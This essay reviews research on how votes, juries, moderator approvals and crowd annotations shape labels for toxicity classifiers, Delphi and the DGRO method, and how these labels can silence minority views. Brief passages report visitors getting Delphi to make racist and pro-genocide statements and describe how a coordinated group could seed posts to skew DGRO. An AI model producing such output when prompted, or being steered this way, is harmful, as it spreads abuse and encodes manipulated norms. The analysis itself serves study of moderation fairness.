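A comment with many upvotes may simply be good, so the only sure way to find out whether voters follow one another is to add fake votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) did this in *Social influence bias*, on a news-discussion site they could not name for legal reasons. Over five months, the experiment covered 101,281 comments, some of which received a fake upvote or downvote at random.

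MIT News reported that a fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its average final rating by 25%. A fake downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently wanted to correct it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says these reactions cancelled out in the final ratings. He also says the fake votes at least partly changed people's opinions, rather than just attracting different voters.

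A single unfair downvote did no lasting damage on average, which is reassuring about pile-ons. But the correction depends on sympathetic readers, and someone with an unpopular opinion may have few of them. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, described the correction as "friends" stepping in and wondered whether the site just had an unusually positive culture. In this experiment, upvotes snowballed in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT or general news.

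In a later experiment on Reddit, reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) planted random votes on 93,019 posts and either 96,486 or 128,316 comments (the paper gives both figures), then checked the scores after four days. Not counting the planted vote, a fake upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a fake downvote lowered it by 5%. A fake downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37% on average. A few very popular comments dominate these averages, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful, but tests less sensitive to extreme scores also showed a difference.

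The two experiments probably got different results because the sites ranked comments differently. The first site listed the newest comments first, so people could still find a downvoted comment and correct its score. Reddit ranks comments by their votes and shows only the top 200 by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that one early downvote was sometimes enough to push a comment out of sight. If so, the low score is partly a product of the ranking and doesn't reflect the judgment of everyone who visited the page, since visitors who never saw the comment couldn't correct its score.

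Hiding the score until people have voted would make their judgments more independent. Glenski and Weninger report that Wu and Huberman compared two platforms, one of which hid scores in this way. Ratings on that platform followed regular patterns, whereas visible ratings tended to produce either neutral opinions or a polarised consensus. But hiding scores doesn't help if the platform still uses them to decide what people see. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of arguments about guns on Reddit, suggests removing downvotes but keeping reports, or showing how many votes came from a community's active members and how many from outsiders.

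### What people do after a downvote

Several studies have found that people post more after being downvoted. Cheng and colleagues analysed 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites. They paired authors who had similar histories and had written comments of similar predicted quality, but the community had liked one comment and disliked the other. Afterwards, the downvoted authors posted about 30% more often than before and the upvoted authors about 20% more often. Authors who got no votes posted about 15% less often and were the most likely to leave. *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, by Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu, also found that users of a restaurant review site were more likely to stay after negative feedback than after no feedback.

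Cheng and colleagues reported that downvoted commenters later wrote worse comments and downvoted other people more in the following week. The researchers measured quality with a model trained to predict a comment's upvote share from its words, and its predictions showed modest agreement with human ratings. A dissenter who responded to downvotes by arguing more openly for an unpopular view could therefore count as writing worse comments.

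After someone posted a badly received comment on CNN's website, their next comments in the thread got an upvote share 48 percentage points lower than the wording predicted. A better prediction model might shrink that gap, but part of it is probably a reaction to the commenter. Anyone who used those votes as labels would be treating that reaction as a judgment of the text.

Deolankar, Fong and Sriram of the University of Michigan studied the same question on Reddit. They followed 17,525 users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments (Dolan, 2026, *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*). People who attract downvotes may be keener posters anyway, so the researchers compared falls in karma, each user's public reputation score, that were equal in size but not equally noticeable. For example, a fall from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than a fall from 102 to 100. If users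 post more after the more noticeable fall, the difference is probably a reaction to the bad news itself.

Downvoted users posted more, and tended to continue until their karma had recovered. They stayed in the communities that had downvoted them and also began posting in new ones. When the score of a user's strongly worded comment fell below zero, they tended to use milder language the next time they mentioned the topic. Fong attributes this behaviour to people trying to repair their reputations.

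These observations come from real users, but the finding about tone covers only people who mentioned the topic again, so it misses anyone who dropped it. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* leaves open whether the findings extend to more emotional subjects such as politics and religion. It also raises the question of whether a site where everybody drifts towards moderate opinions might itself be an echo chamber. For a training set, milder language is an improvement if it replaces abuse, but not if the crowd has taught someone to hedge a blunt but legitimate minority view.

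Cheng and colleagues found that later comments got worse after downvotes, while the Michigan team found that they became more moderate. The studies used different measures, and a comment can use gentler words and still be less popular. The settings also differ, and Fong expects the Reddit results to apply mainly where users have some kind of public reputation to protect. Removing the downvote button doesn't obviously settle the question. When a restaurant review site did so, it got fewer but better reviews, as the title of Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026), *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, indicates.

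### People who never post

Studies of downvoted users leave out everyone who kept quiet because they expected downvotes. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German political scientist, called the process behind this kind of self-censorship a spiral of silence. In her account, people who think they are in the minority speak less, so their view looks rarer and others who share it become less willing to express it.

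For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) privately asked active members of political subreddits about their opinions and analysed 439 answers from 58 people in twelve subreddits. Participants said they were likely to post only 27.9% of the views that they thought most members did not share, about half the rate for views they thought the majority held. The researchers counted only views that the participant thought the subreddit should allow.

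The gap was smaller for upvoting, which is anonymous. Participants would probably upvote 65.4% of the minority views they agreed with, compared with 83.0% of the majority views. They would also upvote more than half of the minority views that they would not post themselves, provided somebody else posted them. Votes may therefore record some support that comments miss, but only if someone posts the opinion first.

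People can learn to stay quiet without being downvoted themselves. One participant in *When Sounds Hurt and Voices Aren't Heard* (2026), a paper on people with misophonia (a strong aversion to certain sounds), values a subreddit that is "not just going to downvote me into oblivion". The paper describes how users treat votes on other people's posts as votes on their own, and so work out what they can say before they say it. But in a survey experiment by Chen and Han, described in The Society Pages, the possibility of dislikes did not deter women from posting anonymously about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

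Zhao and colleagues found that participants were less willing to post minority views in subreddits that removed more submissions. Willingness was about 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale for a typical difference in removal rates. The researchers had expected moderation to make people with minority views feel safer. The study had few participants and was not an experiment, so it can't show that removals cause silence. Members might fear that their own comments will be removed, or the strictest subreddits might also have the most biased moderators.

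### Neutral removals in theory

Removals could also discourage a minority even when the moderators are unbiased. In *Spiral of Silence* (CESifo, 2025), Bao and Liu use a mathematical model, which they did not test on real users, to show how this might happen. In the model, a platform removes toxic posts whatever their politics. The remaining posts then face less competition, so each reaches more readers. The larger audience is welcome to an author whose readers are mostly friendly, but it makes matters worse for one whose readers mostly belong to the other side.

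Suppose a dislike hurts an author as much as a like pleases them. Under Bao and Liu's assumptions, the average reaction to a civil post then works out at

reaction per reader = 1/4 − α × (share of readers on the other side)

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much readers care about a post's politics compared with its toxicity. Take the community of 900 majority and 100 minority members, and let α be 0.5. A minority author can expect 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20 per reader, and a majority author 0.25 − 0.05 = +0.20. Removing toxic posts gives both authors more readers, so the majority author becomes more likely to post and the minority author less likely.

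When the groups are closer in size, strong enough hostility discourages both groups. With a 60–40 split, this happens once hostility (α) passes 0.625. Personalised feeds can protect minority authors from hostile readers, but they also shrink the audience and, if moderation is lax, encourage toxic authors within the minority.

Bao and Liu assume that dislikes discourage posting, which seems to contradict what Cheng and colleagues and the Michigan team observed. However, Bao and Liu model the decision to post at all, while the other researchers studied people who had already posted. The assumption and the observations can both hold, because a person can avoid an argument they expect to lose but still argue hard once they have joined one.

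A rough calculation shows how these results fit together. Suppose two opinions are equally common, but people who feel outnumbered are half as likely to post. Those who do post get downvoted and write 30% more, while people on the other side get upvoted and write 20% more, as on the news sites. The opinion of those who feel outnumbered still makes up only about 35% of the posts. The gap could disappear if downvotes led to far more posting than that, or if fewer people stayed silent. A platform could test Bao and Liu's prediction directly by removing different amounts of toxic material in different communities and tracking who keeps posting civil dissent.

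### The next training set

Platforms retrain their models on newer posts, which come from people who are still posting. None of these researchers retrained a classifier to test the effect, so the following is an inference from their results.

Suppose a platform collects 1,000 posts that defend an unpopular opinion, of which 900 are civil and 100 abusive. Half of the civil authors then stop posting, while the abusive ones continue. The next training set has 450 civil posts and 100 abusive ones, so the abusive share rises from 10% to 18%. Even if reviewers label every post correctly, a model trained on the new set is more likely to associate the opinion's vocabulary with abuse. If the labels come from downvotes, the remaining civil posts may be labelled unacceptable too.

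When people return with milder language after being downvoted, their posts provide useful examples of acceptable dissent, and a model might learn from them that the opinion itself is fine. But it would see few examples that are both blunt and acceptable. When somebody later states the same opinion forcefully, the closest match in the training data may be an abusive post.

When members of the minority leave, their votes disappear along with their posts. In the earlier example, 360 of 1,000 members disapproved of the coded threat, 90 of them from the minority. If half the minority leaves and everyone else votes as before, 315 of 950 disapprove. The rate falls from 36% to 33%, and the threat looks slightly more acceptable, because some of the people it targets have left.

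A platform can look for opinions missing from its archive by asking its members privately, as Zhao and colleagues did. On r/politics, 74.4% of news links leaned liberal, compared with 58.6% of the active members they surveyed. Silence is only one possible reason for the gap, since some people post more than others. They also had a language model propose opposing views on contentious topics, within the subreddit's rules, and asked active members to check that the topics were relevant. Other members asked to pick the generated topic from a list of five were right 18.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Developers could use statements like these to test whether a classifier accepts permitted opinions that hardly anyone in the community still posts.

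## Models trained on a community's own verdicts

Besides collecting reports and downvotes, some communities ask members or moderators to review the evidence and decide whether someone broke the rules. These verdicts should make better labels than raw reactions. Researchers have trained models on them for over a decade, and more recently on the content a community leaves up.

### The League of Legends Tribunal

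League of Legends is an online game in which two teams, usually of five players, try to destroy each other's base. In May 2011 its developer, Riot Games, launched the Tribunal to deal with players who insulted others or lost on purpose. Riot used reports only to bring a player before a jury. The rival game Dota 2 muted players automatically after enough reports, and players complained that people used this to mute the innocent.

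*Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) describes how Riot had experienced players judge players who had been reported. Once a player had a few hundred reports, the system picked up to five of the reported matches at random and bundled them into a case. Reviewers read the chat logs, the scores and the reporters' comments, with all names removed, and voted to punish or pardon. About 100 to 150 people voted on each case, and the majority decided. A guilty verdict could get the player banned for a week, a few months or permanently. Reviewers could later see the outcome, and Riot gave them an accuracy score and a ranking based on these verdicts.

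Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, trained a classifier to predict the verdicts. They collected 1.46 million cases, containing 10.9 million reports, from North America, Western Europe and South Korea. For each case they computed 364 features from the matches (such as deaths and gold earned), 28 from the reports and 60 from the chat. These add up to 452, but the paper also gives a total of 534. They measured the tone of the chat by averaging published pleasantness scores for individual words, on a scale from 1 to 9. The averages differed only slightly, at 5.725 for punished players and 5.779 for pardoned ones.

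The classifier was a random forest, which trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions. Blackburn and Kwak report its performance as an AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case of the kind it is meant to detect higher than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Riot sorted verdicts into majority, strong majority and overwhelming majority, but did not publish the cut-offs.

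| What the classifier had to pick out | AUC |
|---|---|
| Punished players among all cases | 0.80 |
| Pardons by an overwhelming majority | 0.88 |
| Punishments by an overwhelming majority | 0.75 |

(The paper's summary describes the first two results as being right 80% and 88% of the time, which is not what an AUC means.)

The classifier separated guilty from innocent players best when nearly all reviewers had agreed. Training on those cases alone also gave the best results on close ones. Blackburn and Kwak reasoned that near-unanimous cases show the most blatant behaviour, but their labels also depend less on chance. If 52% of all potential reviewers would punish a player, a jury of 125 drawn from them would still pardon that player about a third of the time, so the stored label depends partly on which reviewers were drawn. If 80% would punish, a different jury would almost never change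 the verdict. Overwhelming punishments were harder to identify than overwhelming pardons because they looked much like punishments by a strong majority.

The best predictors were the tone of the accused player's messages, how many teammates had reported verbal abuse and how much the accused had written. So the model partly learned to predict a verdict from the number of complaints. That may be reasonable, since worse behaviour attracts more reports. But the reviewers also saw the reports and may have treated a large number of accusers as evidence of guilt, and the data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

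A single vote also covered up to five matches, so it didn't identify the message or action that broke a rule. Reviewers saw the final scores but not how the match unfolded. Players could report someone as unskilled but knew that Riot didn't punish this, and Blackburn and Kwak suspected that some picked a punishable offence instead. The jury was supposed to catch such cases, and Kwak and colleagues found that reporters and neutral reviewers differed significantly over what counted as toxic.

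Riot's staff agreed with the Tribunal about 80% of the time and tended to be stricter. Blackburn and Kwak compared this figure with their classifier's performance and concluded that the classifier could replace the volunteers with no real loss of accuracy. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the classifier's score measured how well it predicted the volunteers' verdicts, not the staff's. Even if it had matched the volunteers in 80% of cases, and its errors were unrelated to theirs, it would have matched the staff in only 68% (0.8 × 0.8, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for cases where the two disagreements cancel out).

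They also proposed, more cautiously, letting software handle the clear cases and leaving the borderline ones to people. They worried more about wrong punishments than wrong pardons, because a wrongly punished player might quit, while a wrongly pardoned one who kept misbehaving would end up back in the Tribunal. Riot later closed the Tribunal and moved to automated penalties.

### What Reddit's moderators approve

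A great advantage of the Tribunal's records was that they included pardons, so a model could learn from behaviour that people had complained about but a jury had allowed. Most moderation datasets lack such cases. Researchers can often work out which comments a moderator removed, but they cannot tell comments that a moderator reviewed and approved from those that no moderator saw. They therefore tend to train models on removed comments and a sample of everything else.

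For *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, Samory (2021) collected over two years of moderation decisions from 49 subreddits that publish their logs through a bot. The comments that moderators approved were often sarcastic, profane or accusatory, and many concerned race, gender, ideology or the moderators. On average, they were more toxic and angrier than comments no moderator had reviewed, and closer to the removed comments in both respects.

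For each subreddit, Samory trained a simple word-based classifier to distinguish removed comments from never-reviewed ones, using equal numbers of each. The median accuracy across subreddits was 74%. Accuracy fell to 58% when the test used removed and approved comments, and the classifier labelled only 46% of the approved comments as acceptable. In a moderator's queue of 100 comments, half of which deserve removal, a classifier with roughly these error rates would remove 35 of the 50 that should go and 27 of the 50 that should stay.

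The "acceptable" class is flawed because it consists of comments that were never reviewed. These are mostly bland, so the classifier can do well by treating swearing and accusations as signs of a violation. The training data has no angry comments that a moderator considered and allowed. Legitimate minority views can easily be among the missing comments, because people are likely to report them and they often come up in heated arguments. The standard test doesn't reveal the problem, since the test set is missing the same kind of comments.

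Training on approved comments raised accuracy on removed and approved comments to 66%, but the task remained hard. The classifier only counted words, and current language models can follow an argument far better. However, a language model trained on the same two classes would have the same gap in its training examples.

Because approval records are rarely available, Samory also looked for substitutes among the never-reviewed comments. Choosing the most toxic ones gave the worst results, perhaps because many of them broke the rules but nobody had checked. Choosing the comments with the lowest vote scores worked better, raising the share of approved comments that the classifier recognised from 46% to 54%. The improvement is small, but developers can use downvotes to find examples of acceptable speech, since a comment that people downvoted and nobody removed may be unpopular but permitted.

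An approval records only what one community's moderators would tolerate. One approved comment in Samory's examples says that many of the billionaires who own Western media are Jewish and "push their agenda", which is a familiar antisemitic claim. A model trained to copy the approvals would learn to keep that comment. The 49 subreddits had volunteered for open moderation, some out of opposition to censorship, so their moderators may be more permissive than most.

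### Delphi

Moderators' decisions apply to one forum, but in October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model for judging almost any everyday act. It rated "killing a bear" as wrong but "killing a bear to save a child" as okay.

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combined several existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit, especially "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers who was in the wrong. The judgments came from paid crowdworkers rather than the forum's votes. Most of the workers whose backgrounds are known were white and American.

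*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes 1.7 million examples used to train a model called Delphi, but these don't represent 1.7 million separate judgments. About 1.45 million come from a dataset of 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". The researchers rephrased the rules as questions, combined them with different details and reversed some to create statements that Delphi should reject. These variations make a model less sensitive to wording but add no new opinions. One of the smaller datasets deliberately left out divisive questions such as capital punishment.

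On examples held back from training, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model. Delphi had been trained on the same sources and style of answer used in the test, so the comparison measures how well it had learned these workers' judgments, not whether its moral judgments were better.

Carnegie Council recounts how visitors quickly got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon after, users had to tick three boxes before asking anything.

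Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that better answers would not solve the problem. Their main objection was to moving from describing opinions to ruling on acts. "Most of the people we asked thought this was wrong" describes an opinion that a survey could check, whereas "It's wrong" is an instruction on how to judge the act. Delphi gave the second kind of answer, so in their view it set norms whatever its makers intended.

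A survey can report a 60–40 split, but a system that has to give one ruling must leave one side out. Delphi's training method pushes a model to estimate the split, because the model does best on average when it gives each answer a probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it. But if the system prints only its most probable answer, the user sees "it's wrong" and never learns that 40% of annotators disagreed.

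Talat and colleagues also reject the analogy with the wisdom of crowds. When fairgoers guess the weight of an ox, their average can be very accurate, because the ox has a weight that can be measured. Condorcet's theorem also needs a right answer. They argue that moral views develop through debate and dissent, and that an average of today's opinions cannot replace that process. They point to hostility towards Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A model trained on a representative crowd there could learn that hostility as morality. They call the result "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority but gives nobody a chance to argue back.

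Jiang and colleagues reply that they only set out to describe people's moral common sense. They base the method on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's judgments of particular cases and look for the principles behind them. They say that drawing conclusions about how anyone ought to act would take further arguments, which they don't make. They also note that Rawls later wanted principles of justice to correct the pattern of judgments, since a whole crowd can share a prejudice.

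Their later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), goes further in that direction by presenting Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgments of US participants and acknowledging its biases and limited grasp of other cultures. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When "have the right" was changed to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Delphi seems to have sometimes treated the original statement as a claim about how the world is, which is the ambiguity that Talat and colleagues complained about.

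The researchers tried two remedies. They collected extra judgments on topics that Delphi had got wrong, which cut the error rate on the original statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a version that combines Delphi's answers with ten written moral rules, such as "do not kill", and uses a logic solver to find conflicting judgments and reach a final verdict. Someone has to choose those rules, but critics can read them and object to them.

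The researchers answer part of the criticism by testing Delphi against human rights, which accepts that the crowd can be wrong by an outside standard. But they also recommend using Delphi in other systems, for example to detect hate speech or to choose the more ethical sentence in a generated story. Its predictions then decide what those systems do, even if they are called descriptive. A system that showed how opinion was split and who was asked would be much closer to a description.

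### Learning from what a community keeps

Delphi needed paid workers to write judgments, but *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes a method, DGRO, that needs no judgments. It starts from the observation that replies that fit in with a community tend to survive and attract engagement, while others get ignored, downvoted or removed. The surviving replies should therefore show what the community accepts.

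The method turns each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. To judge a new reply, it finds the 150 past conversations most similar to the current one and looks at the replies they received. It then calculates how closely the new reply resembles them:

density(x) = average over past replies x_j of exp(−‖x − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − x_j‖ is the distance between two replies, and σ sets how quickly a past reply's influence fades with distance. If σ is 1 and there are only three past replies, a new reply at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from them scores 0.79, and one at distances of 2, 2 and 2.5 scores 0.10.

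DGRO treats the higher-scoring of two replies as the one the community prefers. It trains a language model on many such pairs, using a standard procedure that makes the model more likely to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the other.

Gerard and Volkova first checked whether density predicts real votes. They used pairs of Reddit replies where the votes showed which reply people liked better. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method picked the more popular reply. Random guessing would get 50%.

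| Subreddit | Density across all conversations | Density in similar conversations | Model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |

Looking only at similar conversations helped everywhere, which makes sense because a good answer on one topic may not suit another. The method also did better when the votes were more lopsided, as the Tribunal classifier did on clear cases.

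These results show that popular replies tend to be typical ones, but not that density distinguishes permitted from forbidden speech. The pool of past replies included both the more popular and the less popular member of each pair, and the test did not measure whether the method could recognise a reply that moderators had removed.

Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO to eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and to Russian-language groups that document a conflict on the social network VK. Asking people to label such material can be distressing or ethically difficult, so a method without annotators would be most useful here. Three language models compared the results. Their rankings had correlated strongly with those of human experts in a check on 200 examples. They rated DGRO above the original model in 72% to 81% of comparisons. Its advantage over a model simply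 trained on the community's posts was quite modest, as they rated DGRO higher in only 54% to 58% of comparisons. (For the Reddit community, the paper's text gives 58.8% but its table gives 53.8%.)

The judges scored replies on relevance, meaning how well they fitted the context, and authenticity, meaning how well they matched the community's tone and style. Neither criterion measures safety, since a reply in an eating-disorder community can sound like a member's and still encourage someone to starve.

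### Written rules and rewarded behaviour

A community can reward posts that its rules forbid. Suppose a support forum bans weight-loss tips, but the moderators are slow to act and the tips get long, enthusiastic threads. DGRO would treat the replies and continued discussion as signs of acceptance, and the model would learn to offer such tips. Replies are a doubtful sign of acceptance anyway, because people also reply to things that appal them.

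Gaps like this occur in real communities. The Tribunal's volunteers were more lenient than the staff of the company that made the rules. In the subreddits that Samory studied, comments that moderators had reviewed and approved were angrier and more toxic than comments that were never reviewed, yet they got higher vote scores on average than either those or the removed comments. Members seem to have rewarded some speech that came close to breaking the rules. Enforcement can also depart from the written rules. Earlier research on Reddit found that moderators often remove comments that antagonise them.

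A written rule may be wrong because it is out of date or because the people who wrote it ignored half the community. But a norm that exists only as a dense region in a model's embeddings is much harder to contest than a written one. A developer could at least compare the two by collecting well-rewarded posts that break a written rule and asking moderators and members whether the model should learn from them.

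What a community appears to accept can also depend on who has been excluded. In the community of 900 majority and 100 minority members, suppose everyone answers the same question, and answers are nearly identical within each group but far apart between the groups. The majority's answer then has a density of about 0.9 and the minority's about 0.1. Whenever DGRO compares the two, it marks the minority's answer as the one to avoid, although nobody has called it unacceptable. If half the minority leaves, its density falls to about 0.05. Because the method treats rare answers as rejected ones, people who keep quiet to avoid downvotes also make their own opinion look less acceptable.

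It can miss harm for the same reason. A coded threat that the majority doesn't recognise will stay up, and several similar ones will form a dense region of their own. An organised group could create such a region deliberately by posting and upvoting the same kind of message.

Gerard and Volkova recognise most of these risks. They write that marginalised members, silent readers and people who have left don't contribute to the signal, and that DGRO will reproduce a community's harmful norms along with its harmless ones. They advise against using it across a whole platform, and say that small, polarised or fast-changing communities still need explicit human supervision. For communities with unpopular minorities, the most useful addition would be a record of rare posts that a moderator examined and chose to keep, so that training could treat them as acceptable even if there are few of them.

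## Majority labels in toxicity classifiers and ways to keep annotators apart

Toxicity classifiers score text for insults, threats and hate. They mostly learn from strangers' ratings, whereas League of Legends players and Reddit moderators judged their own communities. Crowd workers usually rate each comment without seeing the conversation around it.

### From five ratings to one label

In the dataset behind Chen and Lee's simulations, for example, about 17,000 US crowd workers rated roughly 107,000 comments, five workers to a comment, from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). A developer who wants a yes-or-no classifier picks a cut-off, such as 1, turns each rating into a vote and stores the majority answer as the label. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Jury Learning* that, at this cut-off, two workers who had rated the same comment in this dataset disagreed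 35.9% of the time.

Majority voting can create noise, although researchers commonly treat annotator disagreement as noise and expect the vote to remove it, as Munir and colleagues document. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. Most of the first sentence's annotators find the phrase offensive and most of the second's do not, so the first sentence is labelled hate speech and the second acceptable. The classifier is then trained to separate the sentences by a difference that may not exist, even if every annotator was consistent.

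Standard tests can hide the problem because they use the same combined labels as training. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity task in which accounting for annotators outside the majority lowered a classifier's AUC from 0.95 to 0.73.

Which comments get flagged also depends on the dataset used to train the classifier. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran nine classifiers, trained on different datasets, on three million comments under videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Nearly half the comments got no flags, and only 0.03% got flags from all nine classifiers. About 17.5% got a flag from exactly one, so whether a real platform flagged them would have depended on which dataset its engineers had used.

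### Dialect bias since 2019

In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that toxicity classifiers overestimated the toxicity of African American English. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite two later studies with the same finding. *ModelCitizens* attributes the bias to ignorance of dialect and of reclaimed language, meaning slurs that members of the targeted groups use among themselves. When annotators who don't know the dialect outnumber those who do, the majority label reflects that ignorance.

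Newer datasets often record who the annotators are, and some recruit them from the group that a post is about. General-purpose language models also now outperform some specialised tools. *ModelCitizens* measured how often various systems' ratings matched those of annotators from the targeted group. On posts about Black people, ratings from Perspective API, a long-established toxicity-scoring service, matched Black annotators' ratings 50.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model from 2025. The test had fewer than 100 such posts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

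Across all eight groups in the test, Perspective API scored 58.6% and OpenAI's own moderation tool 63.6%. These scores are even worse than they look. Only about 40% of the dataset's posts count as toxic, so a program that called everything harmless would get about 60%. (The posts come from a collection of machine-written text about minorities, so performance on real comments could differ.)

### What a representative pool of judges achieves

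Chen and Lee's simulations, published in September 2026, suggest that recruiting a representative crowd helps correct the lopsided labels a lopsided crowd can produce, but doesn't make protection equal.

Chen and Lee varied who sat in the pool of judges and calculated how much "protection" each group got:

protection = (average toxicity before moderation − average toxicity after) / average toxicity before

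The averages come from each group's own ratings. If a group gives all the comments an average rating of 1.2, and those left after moderation an average of 1.05, its protection is 12.5%. The measure covers only perceived toxicity. Chen and Lee did not track whether anybody came to harm, and deleting the peaceful opinion (post B) would count as protection for the majority who detest it.

As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. When one randomly chosen judge decided each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents got less protection than others until they made up about 40% of the pool. When a majority of five judges decided, they had to make up about 70% of it. Under the same majority rule, Black respondents had to make up about 60% to get as much protection as White respondents. In the survey that Chen and Lee used to represent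 the US population, 6% of people were LGB and 15% were Black, so proportional representation would leave both groups far below the shares they needed for equal protection.

Majority voting makes it harder for a minority in the pool to prevail. In a pool that is 40% LGB, a single random judge is LGB 40% of the time, but LGB judges form a majority on only 32% of five-person panels. When any one of the five could remove a comment, LGB respondents were 7.6 to 15.6 percentage points behind others across four realistic pools, compared with 4.2 to 6.4 points under majority voting. Most of the people who could remove a comment were still not LGB.

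The 60% and 70% thresholds are best treated as rough. Each comment had only about five real ratings, so Chen and Lee trained a model to estimate how everyone else would have judged it. On the most toxic comments, the model at first estimated the differences between groups at about half their true size, and at 69% to 81% after a correction. Using estimates may also have raised the LGB threshold. When Chen and Lee applied the single-judge rule to the estimated data, the gap closed at an LGB share of roughly 54%, assuming it narrowed steadily as that share rose.

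The simulations with real judgments overstate the value of having group members in the pool. Only 12.0% of the comments had a rating from any Hispanic respondent, and only 0.8% had two or more, so when a Hispanic judge removed a comment, its "Hispanic" toxicity rating was usually the judge's own. In these simulations, Hispanic protection was 26.6% with a population-matched pool and about 15% with the others. With estimated judgments for every comment, protection was only 2.5 to 4.0 percentage points lower with the other pools.

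Chen and Lee think that people outside a group fail to remove what the group finds toxic. Their regressions suggest a further explanation for the shortfall in removals. As respondents found comments more toxic, Black respondents' demand for removal rose less steeply than White respondents', and LGB respondents' rose less steeply than other respondents'. Women and Asian respondents showed the opposite pattern. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from people who find a comment toxic but don't want it removed, and a platform that deleted more to close it would be overriding them.

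### Asking the people a post targets

A platform could instead give a group more say over posts about it and less say over everything else. *ModelCitizens* is the best available test of how much difference this makes. Each of its 6,822 posts has six ratings, three from members of the targeted group and three from outsiders. The two groups disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

Outsiders sometimes missed harm that group members saw and sometimes saw harm where members saw none, so adding outsiders to an annotator pool doesn't simply make it more lenient. When the researchers placed posts in machine-written conversations for context, outsiders missed more harm on average, but they still saw too much harm more often than they missed it.

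The annotators had to say whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so annotators outside that group had to guess how its members would react. Weerasooriya and colleagues found that people are generally bad at this kind of guessing in politics. They asked Democrats, Republicans and independents what the other camps would find offensive, and compared the guesses with what those camps said. Republicans' guesses were the least accurate.

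*ModelCitizens* then trained the same language model on three versions of the labels and tested it on 669 posts, using the targeted groups' labels as the correct answers.

| Source of the training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 64.3% |
| Outsiders only | 72.3% |
| Majority of both halves | 74.9% |
| Targeted group only | 75.2% |

The model trained on the targeted group's labels had an advantage, since the test used labels from the same source. Even so, it beat the model trained on both halves by only about two posts. Giving the targeted group half the votes worked almost as well as giving it all the votes, but in an ordinary annotator pool the group would rarely have close to half.

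Members of the group may disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. Each annotated texts containing a slur that members of their own community have reclaimed, with 100 texts per slur. The annotators said whether the word was derogatory, whether it expressed pride or camaraderie, and whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech.

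The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce and 0.8 counts as high. Alpha never passed 0.33 on any question. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report a text by someone from the group itself. Interviews suggested that family, upbringing and personal history explained some of the differences. Two annotators read a tweet about a "lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

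These 21 people came from networks for AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that the participants represent their communities. Alpha may also exaggerate the disagreement. When almost everybody gives the same answer to almost every text, there is little variation to agree about, so alpha can be near zero. That might explain the lowest score on reporting, −0.06, for outsiders' use of the n-word.

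The finding still limits any rule that relies on asking the group. If 40% of a community would report a text and 60% would leave it up, a majority of three randomly chosen members would vote to report it 35% of the time, so the stored label would depend heavily on who was chosen. A platform could ask more members, but it would then be taking a majority vote within the minority group, and members who disagreed would still be outvoted.

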